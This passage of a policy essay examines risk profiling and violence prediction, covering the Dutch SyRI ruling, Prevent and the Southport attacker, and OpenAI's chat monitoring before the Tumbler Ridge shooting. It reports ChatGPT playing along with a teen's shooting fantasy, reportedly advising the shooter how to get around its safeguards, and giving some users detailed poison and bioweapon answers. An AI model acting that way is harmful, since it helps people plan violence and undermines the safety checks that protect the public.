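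But the court ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance, mainly because so much about SyRI was secret. The government refused to reveal the indicators or the model, arguing that cheats would change their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not predict who would commit an offence, but the court could not check this. Nor could the court tell whether the indicators were valid, or whether they treated poor people and immigrants as suspicious. This was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The analysts' review did not solve the problem, because how they made their final selection was also secret.

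The people affected were even less able to check. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it did not have to tell individuals that it had searched their records or written a risk report about them. People who did not know about a report could hardly contest it, though it could stay on file for two years and police and prosecutors could request it.

The court also objected to the amount of data the law allowed. It covered 17 categories, including debts, education, housing and health insurance, and the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each public body decided for itself whether its own data was necessary. No independent body assessed the combined data beforehand, and the committee that advised the minister consisted largely of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

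The court said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8, and it did not order the government to publish the model. It objected to keeping the model secret "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". A future government might therefore be able to keep a model secret if independent experts could inspect it. The Dutch government did not appeal the ruling.

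### Would the same reasoning apply to mass murder?

The case for keeping the indicators secret is much stronger when the target is someone planning a massacre, because a terrorist who learns them could kill thousands of people, whereas a benefit cheat may cost the public some money. The best compromise is probably for a judge or regulator to inspect the model and its errors in private while the government publishes overall results, such as how many people the model flagged and how many of them turned out to be dangerous. This kind of oversight can still fail, as it did when the NSA broke the rules of the secret court that supervised its phone records programme.

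Preventing mass death is worth far more than preventing fraud, so a court might also accept much more intrusion for that purpose. But it should insist on evidence that the system works, even though such evidence is hard to get for rare attacks. Otherwise a sufficiently frightening threat could justify something like Bostrom's panopticon.

### The childcare benefits scandal

A scandal in the Dutch tax administration shows that independent courts are not enough. For more than a decade, officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters for claiming childcare benefits. They often demanded the whole amount back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. Families fell into debt, and some parents lost their homes or jobs.

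From 2013, the tax administration used a risk model other than SyRI to choose which claims to check by hand. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials checking the claims were not told why a claim had scored highly. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

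Harsh repayment rules caused much of this harm, and many investigations began with suspicions about particular childcare agencies. But the model's scores helped determine who faced those rules, and an unexplained high score gave officials a reason to suspect people who had done nothing wrong. Parents could go to court, but courts can protect people from a bad system only if judges are willing to question the officials who run it. The country's highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

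### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The European Union's AI Act has since banned using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is "based solely" on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics (Article 5(1)(d)). Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance.

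The European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban two days later. One of their examples, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, is a police force predicting crime from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, which "may be assumed to be prohibited". According to Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, the guidelines also count number of children and level of debt as personal characteristics. The ban mainly affects private companies when they make such predictions for the police, although DLA Piper (2025) notes that it can apply to them in other cases too. A European police force that used Xinjiang's points for age and ethnicity to predict crime would obviously violate the ban.

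The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover crime prediction in general. Police can still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. They can usually also predict where crimes will happen, as Geolitica tried to do. A system like SyRI might also escape the ban, because its operators could say that it looked for contradictions in existing records rather than predicting crimes.

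This line is sensible in principle because it protects people from suspicion based on who they are while letting police act on what someone has done. In practice, a police force might try to get around the ban by adding one weak fact to a profile, and regulators and courts will have to decide when such a fact is enough.

Tools that can still legally assess someone's risk of offending count as "high-risk" under the Act, so their makers must test them, document how they work and allow for human oversight. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the ban on predicting crime from profiles.

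The Act also exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for national security. An intelligence agency searching for future terrorists could therefore score a whole population without breaking this ban, but its government would still have to justify the search under Article 8 of the human rights convention.

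## The UK's Prevent programme and the Southport attacker

Prevent, the British government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, relies mainly on teachers, doctors and others, rather than software, to report people who worry them. Counter-terrorism police then decide whether to take each case further. Between 2019 and 2021, a school in Lancashire reported a boy named Axel Rudakubana three times. Police closed the case each time, and in July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Officials in Xinjiang detained huge numbers of people over meaningless flags, whereas the flags about Rudakubana were correct but British officials did not act on them effectively.

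### From a referral to a Channel panel

Prevent began in 2003 and covers England, Scotland and Wales. Since 2015, schools, universities, health services, councils, prisons and police have had a legal duty to consider how to keep people from being drawn into terrorism. Anyone else can make a referral too. The lawyer David Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, a review he wrote as interim Prevent commissioner, describes what happens next:

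1. Police check the person against their records and recommend what to do.
2. A counter-terrorism case officer assesses the referral, and a supervisor decides whether to close it or gather more information.
3. If they gather more, the two then decide whether they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person is "vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism", which is the test in the law.
4. If they do, the case goes to one of about 200 Channel panels. Each is a monthly meeting, chaired by the local council, of police, teachers, health staff, housing officers and social workers.

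A panel can offer help with things like housing, education and mental health. It can also pay for a mentor, often a former police officer, teacher or social worker, who normally meets the person at least four to six times. If someone refuses any of this support and police still see a risk of terrorism, police can manage the case with other agencies but cannot force the person to accept help.

Prevent received 6,922 referrals in the year to March 2024. Schools and colleges made 40% of them, and the median age of those referred was 16. Police judged 87% unsuitable for a panel, and by May 2024 the panels had taken up 512 cases, or 7% of referrals. A panel takes someone on when it thinks they need help, not when it has shown that they would have attacked anyone, so the 7% doesn't measure the programme's precision. Precision is hard to measure even afterwards, because someone who never turns violent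 may have been harmless all along, or a mentor may have dissuaded them.

### Axel Rudakubana, 2019 to 2024

The fullest account of the case is the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), by the retired judge Adrian Fulford. In October 2019, when Rudakubana was 13, he told the children's counselling service Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he thought had bullied him. He admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times. Range High School expelled him, and he moved to The Acorns School, a unit for excluded pupils. When the deputy head asked why he had taken the knife, he answered, "to use it". The Acorns School made the first Prevent referral that December, after he looked up American school shootings during a lesson.

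Six days later he returned to Range High School by taxi, with a kitchen knife and a hockey stick he had modified as a weapon. He could not get to the boy he wanted to kill, so he attacked another pupil with the stick. He pleaded guilty to assault and weapons offences, and the youth court put him under the supervision of the youth justice service for ten months. The Acorns School made two more Prevent referrals in 2021.

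| Referral | What the school reported | Closed | Reason police gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2019 | Carrying a knife with intent to stab, violent online searches, worsening behaviour | 31 January 2020 | No terrorism concern, and other agencies were supporting him |
| 1 February 2021 | Instagram posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's rule in Libya | 15 February 2021 | He had not written the posts, and they showed no extremist ideology |
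| 22 April 2021 | Looking at material about an attack at London Bridge, and comments about the IRA, MI5 and Israel | 7 May 2021 | No extreme views, and the comments came up in discussions of current affairs |

In August 2021 he downloaded a document containing an al-Qaeda training manual. In January 2022 he ordered castor beans (the source of the poison ricin), chemicals and laboratory equipment from Amazon without having to prove his age.

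On 17 March 2022 he went missing, and police found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone to get his social media accounts deleted, and he mentioned making poison. The officers, two probationary constables, took him home to his parents. Lancashire Constabulary opened an investigation into the knife but soon closed it, reasoning that his mental health explained his actions.

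After that he rarely left home. Over two years, he attended his next school 0.7% of the time. He bought a bow and arrows, and he used details from two adults' driving licences to order three machetes. In July 2024 he ordered two kitchen knives. On 22 July his father stopped him from taking a taxi to Range High School. A week later he took one of the knives to the dance class, where he killed Bebe King, who was six, Elsie Dot Stancombe, who was seven, and Alice da Silva Aguiar, who was nine. He wounded ten other people, eight of them children. He was 17, and is now serving a life sentence with a minimum term of 52 years.

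### Why police closed the referrals

British law defines terrorism as serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Rudakubana was obsessed with violence and resented other pupils, but he had no clear cause, so the officers concluded that he was not a case for Prevent.

They could have decided otherwise. The school's first referral used the programme's category for school massacres, according to The Political Quarterly. Six months earlier, the heads of Prevent at the Home Office and in the police had asked Channel panels to treat an "obsessive interest in public massacres of any kind" as a possible warning sign. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament in April 2026, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said that turning him away for lack of a fixed ideology went against the guidance of the time. She also admitted that the thresholds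 were unclear and that officers applied them inconsistently. Such decisions were common. In 2019–20, Channel took up only about 4% of referrals that involved a mixed, unstable or unclear ideology.

The officers also made their decisions without much of the evidence. Counter-terrorism police never obtained The Acorns School's record of his searches on one day in November 2019, which would have shown that he was lying when he said he looked only at things other pupils looked at. After the hockey stick attack, officers searched his devices using very few search terms and found nothing significant. After the first referral, an assessor had recommended gathering more information, and Anderson thinks police should have done so.

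Police made a worse mistake by judging each of the three referrals separately, even though the same case officer handled them all. Posts about Gaddafi mean little on their own, but by 2021 the boy who posted them had already gone to a school intending to kill someone.

A made-up example shows how much information this can waste. Suppose that one in 10,000 pupils is dangerous, and that each of three warning signs is five times as common among dangerous pupils as among harmless ones. An officer who considers the signs one at a time will put the risk at about one in 2,000 each time, while an officer who considers them together can multiply the likelihood ratios (5 × 5 × 5 = 125) and put it at about one in 80. This assumes that the signs are independent. Rudakubana's were not fully independent, because one school reported all of them, so the gain in his case would have been smaller, but still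 large because the earlier signs included an actual attack.

### Nobody's responsibility

Fulford's most important conclusion was that no agency took responsibility for the danger Rudakubana posed to other people. Local police thought Prevent was in charge once someone had referred him to it. Prevent left him to other agencies. Social workers concentrated on protecting him from harm, because that is what the child protection system is for. The Southport Inquiry called the result a "merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'".

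Agencies also lost information as they passed the case around, so their assessments became milder. In March 2020 the youth justice service rated his risk of causing serious harm as medium, apparently without knowing that he had said he meant to use his knives. In December 2020 it lowered the rating to low. In February 2024 his case manager at the children's mental health service answered "none" when asked about the risk he posed to others. Fulford found that nothing had happened in those years to make him less dangerous. When he changed schools in 2022, The Acorns School sent a full safeguarding file to the new school, but nobody there opened it until after the murders.

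Many of the professionals attributed his violence to autism, which doctors diagnosed in December 2020. Fulford stressed that autism in general is not linked to violence. He concluded that in this boy's case it made an existing obsession with violence more dangerous, but that staff treated it as an excuse.

The attacker's parents knew more than anyone else. His father had hidden one of the machetes, and on 22 July 2024 he saw a knife and the bow and arrows. Both parents then cleaned their son's room and found more of what he had bought. They told nobody, because they feared that the authorities would take him into care or custody. Fulford had no doubt that police would have arrested the son if his parents had reported what they knew.

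### The 67 recommendations

The inquiry made 67 recommendations. In the first three, it said its second phase should consider a single agency to manage children who pose a high risk of serious harm, one risk assessment that every service can use, and powers to restrict such children's internet access. It also recommended that police should not normally close a Prevent case involving online behaviour until they have taken reasonable steps to examine that behaviour. When they close a Prevent case, they should tell local police and whoever made the referral.

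In July 2026 the government agreed with all 67 of the inquiry's recommendations and accepted the 30 addressed to central government, according to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026). A senior police officer must now approve the closure of any repeat referral to Prevent, after reviewing the person's whole history. The government has also published principles stating that a person can be referred without having a clear ideology, required two-step age checks for knife sales, and set up a taskforce on extreme violence. It intends to make planning a mass-casualty attack a crime even when the attacker has no ideology.

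These changes would fix specific failures in the Rudakubana case, but not the largest, which is that no single agency is responsible for a violent child whom Prevent turns away. That gap will remain until the second phase reports in spring 2027. The victims' families wanted more evidence of action and complained that nobody had lost their job, according to LBC's *Young people ‘must be diverted from impulses that led to Southport attack’*.

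### Was the attack preventable?

Fulford concluded that the attack would not have happened if the parents had reported what they knew. He also found it highly likely that proper arrangements from December 2019 onwards would have prevented it.

Both conclusions could be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. An inquiry examines a murderer's past after the murder, so even a remark in an art lesson can look like a warning. Fulford did not compare Rudakubana with boys who said and searched for similar things but never hurt anyone.

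Prevent's figures suggest there are many of them. In 2023–24 it received about 2,500 referrals of people it classed as vulnerable but with no ideology or terrorism risk, and about 140 in the school massacre category. Anderson names ten people known to Prevent who went on to carry out attacks between 2017 and 2024. The programme received roughly 50,000 referrals in that period, or about 5,000 for each attacker. The true rate of attackers could be higher, since his list may be incomplete and Prevent may have stopped some attacks. Even so, police could not treat everyone referred as a future murderer.

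But a typical referral is the wrong comparison for Rudakubana, who had admitted carrying a knife in order to use it, attacked a pupil, and then gone out with another knife. People who have done all of that are much rarer. The inquiry's second phase, which also took evidence from OpenAI, heard about roughly 1,500 violence-fixated people, meaning people with a dangerous preoccupation with violence who often have no ideology. Suppose that 15 of them would try to kill if left alone. Then 99% would not, and locking them all up would be indefensible. But giving every one of them a caseworker would take only 100 staff if each handled 15 people. (Apart from the 1,500, these numbers are invented.)

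Some people also saw the danger at the time. On 4 December 2019, The Acorns School warned police of the "potential for a serious incident" if he did not get the right support, and worried that he would "fall through the cracks" because he lived in one council's area and had a doctor in another's. The school's warning is much better evidence than a warning sign noticed only after the murders.

The incident on the bus is a stronger example, because police did not have to predict anything. Carrying a knife in public was already a crime, and he had told them what he wanted to do with it. Lancashire Constabulary accepted that it had an opportunity to arrest him, according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*. Fulford thought officers would then probably have searched his home and found the castor beans and the al-Qaeda manual. He was 15, so a court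 might have released him before July 2024, but the agencies would have known that he was trying to make a poison.

The case that Prevent could have stopped him is weaker. Fulford and the government both think police should have sent him to a Channel panel, and they are probably right, because a panel would at least have brought the agencies together. But Channel is voluntary, and Rudakubana avoided most of the help that other services offered him. Channel did take on Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014. He hid his beliefs from his mentor at their first meeting, and the further meetings police had commissioned never took place. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. Anderson thinks even a well-run programme might not have prevented the murder. Ahmed Hassan was in Channel when he bombed a London Underground train at Parsons Green in 2017.

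### Should Prevent cover people without an ideology?

Civil liberties groups have long argued that Prevent turns teachers and doctors into informants on people who have broken no law, discourages pupils from discussing politics, and casts suspicion on Muslims in particular. The Southport case gives them some support, because the second and third referrals, which many people now see as missed warnings, were about legal social media posts and classroom comments. If a school reported every pupil with opinions about Gaddafi or Israel, most of those pupils would just be interested in the news.

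Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, challenges the official account on different grounds in its *Prevent Learning Review*. It points out that police referred Rudakubana in December 2019 to a "vulnerability support hub", where counter-terrorism officers worked with mental health staff. The official review of his case did not examine the outcome of this referral. If the hub did assess him, he had more contact with counter-terrorism police than is usually assumed, and further contact might not have helped. Prevent Watch raises a fair question, but does not show that the hub did anything with the referral.

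Dropping the ideology requirement makes the civil liberties problem worse, because the requirement at least limits whom counter-terrorism police can take an interest in. Many teenagers watch gory videos or read about school shootings, and a referral puts them on a counter-terrorism database even if police close the case within days.

William Shawcross, who reviewed Prevent for the government in 2023, objected instead that people with unclear ideologies were distracting the programme from Islamists, who carried out 67% of terrorist attacks in Britain between 2018 and 2023. He knew of no terrorist attack by someone with a mixed or unclear ideology, partly because an attack without an ideological cause does not legally count as terrorism. Those figures do not include Jake Davison, who murdered five people in Plymouth in 2021. A local Prevent official had advised informally that Davison was not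 suitable for referral, and *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* attributes this to the same lack of a clear ideology.

The government replies that people can be at risk of radicalisation before they settle on an ideology, and that Channel offers them support rather than punishment. Anderson agrees that Prevent should keep accepting people who are fascinated by extreme violence, noting that it is easier to divert someone before an ideology takes hold than to change their mind afterwards. He points out that Prevent is tiny compared with children's social care, which received over 620,000 referrals in 2023–24. In the longer term, he wants to connect Prevent to a wider system for preventing violence, with one entry point for everybody.

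Anderson's long-term plan is the better one because it would let a teacher report a frightening pupil without having to call him a possible terrorist. In October 2026 the inquiry heard that councils similarly need guidance on people prone to violence, so that they do not have to decide who might be a terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*).

A separate agency would still have to decide how closely to look at each person. Counter-terrorism police are considering compulsory checks of online activity for everyone referred to Prevent, including those whose cases they now close at the first stage. Such a check might have exposed Rudakubana's interests. At the 2023–24 rate of referrals, police would also have to check the online activity of nearly 7,000 people a year, half of them aged 16 or under. The Home Office said in July 2026 that the police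 were still working out whether the law allows these checks.

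## OpenAI's monitoring of chats and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Some people reveal violent thoughts to chatbots, and the companies that run the chatbots can read what they write. In June 2025, OpenAI staff read conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had described gun violence to ChatGPT. The company closed her account but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. No law required OpenAI to report her, so its managers decided whether to do so by applying a threshold the company had set for itself.

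### From a chat to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a chat can lead to a call to the police. Software scans what users write and do for signs of misuse. Some tools compare text and files with lists of known harmful material, and others use AI models to judge what a user seems to be doing. When the software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the conversation and checks the user's earlier behaviour for patterns. If the user has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI bans the account and tries to stop them from opening another. The user can appeal.

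A few cases go on to investigators, who rate the risk using structured criteria and can ask mental health experts for advice. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Considering a user's messages together avoids one of the mistakes of Prevent's officers, who judged each report about the Southport attacker separately. But OpenAI's reviewers know only what the user has typed or uploaded, and a novelist, a bored teenager and a future murderer might all ask ChatGPT to act out a shooting. Unlike the police, the reviewers can't speak to a teenager's parents or find out whether there is a gun in the house.

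The words "to others" exclude suicide. In September 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the authorities, because it considered those conversations especially private, according to El Observador's *OpenAI admite que revisa conversaciones en ChatGPT*. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or hundreds of thousands of people, have chats that show signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be reasonable to call the authorities when a minor seriously discussed suicide and the company could not reach the parents.

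### The account OpenAI banned

Van Rootselaar wrote about gun violence over several days. Some employees thought her messages might be a sign of real violence to come and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper summarising a Wall Street Journal report. The government of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the reviewers concluded she was a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

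OpenAI's staff were already divided over when to call the police. That summer, people from several departments met to discuss about ten cases and agree on criteria. The investigators wanted far more referrals, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company also worried about the distress to a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced.

One of the ten cases involved a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. OpenAI had reported that student to the police. Another involved a teenager in Texas who asked ChatGPT to imagine him shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of his school, pictures of himself holding a gun, and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT went along with his requests for hours. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him.

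Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since then, but someone can be a serious risk and never attack anyone, so this does not show that the decision was right. The gun and the map were evidence from outside the fantasy, and they would have justified at least a discreet check by someone who could talk to the school.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

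If a company bans a user without telling the police, the user is warned and can open another account and write more carefully, while the police, who could check for a weapon, don't learn about the chats.

### The letter to Canada

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. On 26 February, the company's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to them that in June 2025 OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She said the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user who is about to attack may not mention the target, the means or the timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated system should be.

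O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. But OpenAI did not refer the account it had already banned. A company that loosens its criteria should review its most serious old cases, which would take much less work than looking for new ones.

In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. We don't know whether a referral would have saved anyone. Canadian police would have had eight months before the shooting to visit the shooter and look for guns. But a referral only helps if the police do something useful with it. British police found the Southport attacker with a knife before his attack and took him home.

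### From 15 a year to 200 a quarter

Before the change, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the report that Mint summarises. From July to September 2026 it made more than 200 referrals. At that rate it would make over 800 a year, more than 26 times as many as before.

Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users it had been monitoring. OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as evidence.

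One of the stories was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a lot, because a sentence that looks like a plan may be part of a fictional story the user was writing with the chatbot. The other story was about cyberstalking in Florida, and neither shows how the other referrals turned out.

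The number of referrals doesn't measure how many of them were right. If 100 ChatGPT users would commit a serious attack in a given year, OpenAI's 800 referrals might include 80 of them, which would be an excellent result, or only four, in which case police would have visited 796 harmless people and missed 96 attackers. The earlier figure of 15 to 30 is also ambiguous, because OpenAI might have reported only the clearest cases or picked them badly.

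The increase probably comes mostly from the looser criteria, though the number of users may also have grown, and the two figures may not count the same things. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has become better at finding dangerous people. The company also has a strong incentive to report more, because dozens of plaintiffs are suing it over a person it didn't report, while few people are likely to sue over an unnecessary police visit.

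Even arrests would be an imperfect measure of precision, because police might arrest a harmless person because of the referral alone. Still, OpenAI could ask police what they found in each case, such as a weapon, a written plan or nothing at all. To estimate how many threats it misses, it could check how many people it banned for violence but did not refer to police were later charged with a violent crime. That would require help from the police and careful privacy rules, but it would have identified Van Rootselaar's case.

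OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. For now, OpenAI publishes more detailed figures on requests from governments. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI now seems to alert police to possible emergencies much more often than they ask it for help with one.

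The company is also trying to intervene earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account after several such chats. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their child's if it closes the child's account over violence. A message to a parent is much less frightening than a visit from the police, and the parent can check the child's bedroom for a gun, though the Southport attacker's parents found his weapons and told nobody.

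### Questions about poisons and pathogens

A biological attack could kill far more people than a school shooting. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that since the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but reported none of the users to the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

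Some of them had received detailed answers. The questions covered ricin, spreading pathogens through the air, and vaccine-resistant measles. Experts who reviewed the chats found some of the instructions accurate enough to be lethal and simple enough for someone with only high-school biology, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI replied that its safeguards had become "significantly stronger".

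If OpenAI suspends an account after ChatGPT has answered such a question, the user still has the answer. Refusing to answer is therefore more important here than monitoring, though monitoring can still catch people who keep trying.

"Imminent and credible" is also a poor test for this kind of threat. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may need months of laboratory work, whereas a would-be school shooter may be able to attack the next day. If police hear about the pathogen only when an attack is imminent, they will probably be too late. The user may also never mention a target, because an attacker can spread a contagious disease without choosing one.

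Most people who ask such questions are surely not murderers. They may be students, thriller writers, or people testing whether the chatbot will refuse. But so many people could die that even a low chance of real intent could justify a check. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 10,000 of these users would go on to kill 1,000 people. The expected toll would then be 0.1 deaths per user, or 30 deaths for 300 users. The true chance may be much lower, since making a weapon is harder than reading about one. Police could feasibly look into a few hundred people a year.

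The check can start without the police. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI already has programmes that give approved researchers fewer restrictions. If real virologists can identify themselves and get the answers they need, an anonymous user who keeps trying to get around refusals is more suspicious, and a referral is easier to justify.

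People sent similar questions to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. US law does not generally require any of these companies to report such questions. In its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic reserved the right to disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's privacy policy let it share data if it believed in good faith that this was reasonably necessary to protect its users or the public from harm. Both policies allowed the company to call the police but did not specify when it would. OpenAI's rule is more specific, so outsiders can at least argue about whether the company followed it.

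These differences matter because users can easily switch chatbots. Someone OpenAI has banned can ask another company's chatbot the same question, and that company will not know about the ban unless the two share information. Nobody monitors a model that a user runs on their own computer.

### The lawsuit and the chat logs

British Columbia and the local school district are suing OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence and for "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want the company to pay for the emergency response and a new school, and to change how ChatGPT works. Tom's Hardware notes that there were already 37 other lawsuits in the United States over the shooting.

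The province argues that OpenAI cannot excuse its silence by citing the user's privacy. The company had her name, email address and approximate location, and the privacy policy that applied in Canada allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. This is a good argument that OpenAI was free to call the police. Whether it had a legal duty to do so is a harder question, because the same policy left the choice to OpenAI.

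The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter's violent thinking, and it criticises OpenAI for instructing its models to "assume best intentions". The magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If that is right, OpenAI is in a very different position from a teacher who fails to report a pupil, because its own product took part in the conversations that alarmed its staff.

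British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and its dealings with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner wants to know whether OpenAI used personal information appropriately, including whether ChatGPT's responses could influence users' behaviour.

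OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs in the California lawsuits secret. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of its request. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts when companies can disclose users' electronic messages. The judge said that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

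The judge allowed the parties to black out tactical advice and instructions for making weapons. They must file the rest of the complaints publicly by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders can then judge how alarming the messages were, though they will already know about the shooting when they read them.

If courts decide that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, companies will have more freedom to give any user's conversations to the police without a warrant. The Supreme Court's ruling on phone locations might stop the government from demanding those conversations without a warrant, but the Fourth Amendment does not generally stop a company from volunteering them.

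### Should the law make companies report?

Families of the victims say OpenAI knew enough to warn the police and chose not to. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants the federal government to set a clear threshold for reporting. He told reporters this would protect Canadians and protect companies from privacy complaints, because they would be "just following the law", according to paNOW.

A legal threshold would also let Parliament, which has no commercial interest in the decision, set one rule for every company. OpenAI's leaders overruled employees who wanted to call the police, and they had commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for reporting customers.

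In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues against compulsory reporting. He accepts that a referral would have been better in this case, but thinks a legal duty would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. If the threshold were too low, innocent people could face police investigations. The reasoning for such a duty could extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since companies handle nearly everything people write. He would instead require companies to publish their criteria for reporting and the number of people they report, and have the government write common standards if the criteria prove too strict.

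Geist is right that the government should not have needed a meeting with executives to learn how OpenAI made its decisions. He is less convincing when he says the company should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. OpenAI may well have followed its process in June 2025, but the process itself was flawed. Publishing a bad threshold makes it easier to criticise but does not oblige anyone to change it.

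His comparison with email is weaker in practice than in principle, because OpenAI already scans chats and has staff read the ones its software flags. Most people would object to Google reading their emails and reporting the worrying ones, but the question here is the narrower one of what OpenAI should do once an employee has read a chat and believes someone may die.

American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. This material is easier to identify than a real threat of violence, because an abuse image is normally evidence of a crime in itself and software can recognise copies of known images. A violent fantasy is usually legal, and no software can reliably determine whether the person intends to act on it.

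The American law also does not require companies to search for the images. If it did, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, who may need a warrant. A law on violent chats that copied this approach would give companies an incentive to look less carefully so that they have nothing to report.

### What a false alarm costs

The expected-loss rule suggests that OpenAI's old threshold was much too high. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a police visit costs $5,000, including the distress it causes, and has a 30% chance of stopping an attack that would kill eight people. If each life is worth $10 million, the visit is worthwhile when more than about one in 4,800 of the people visited would otherwise attack. A user who uploads a picture of himself with a gun and a map of his school is much more likely than that to attack.

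The calculation leaves out the effect on people the police never visit. Many users tell a chatbot things they would not tell anybody else, and some may stop if they think it could lead to a police visit. If fear of referrals caused one extra suicide for every 500 visits, the cost of each visit would rise to $25,000 and the cut-off to about one in 1,000. The visit to the Texas teenager would probably still be worthwhile, but visiting everybody who role-plays a shooting might not be.

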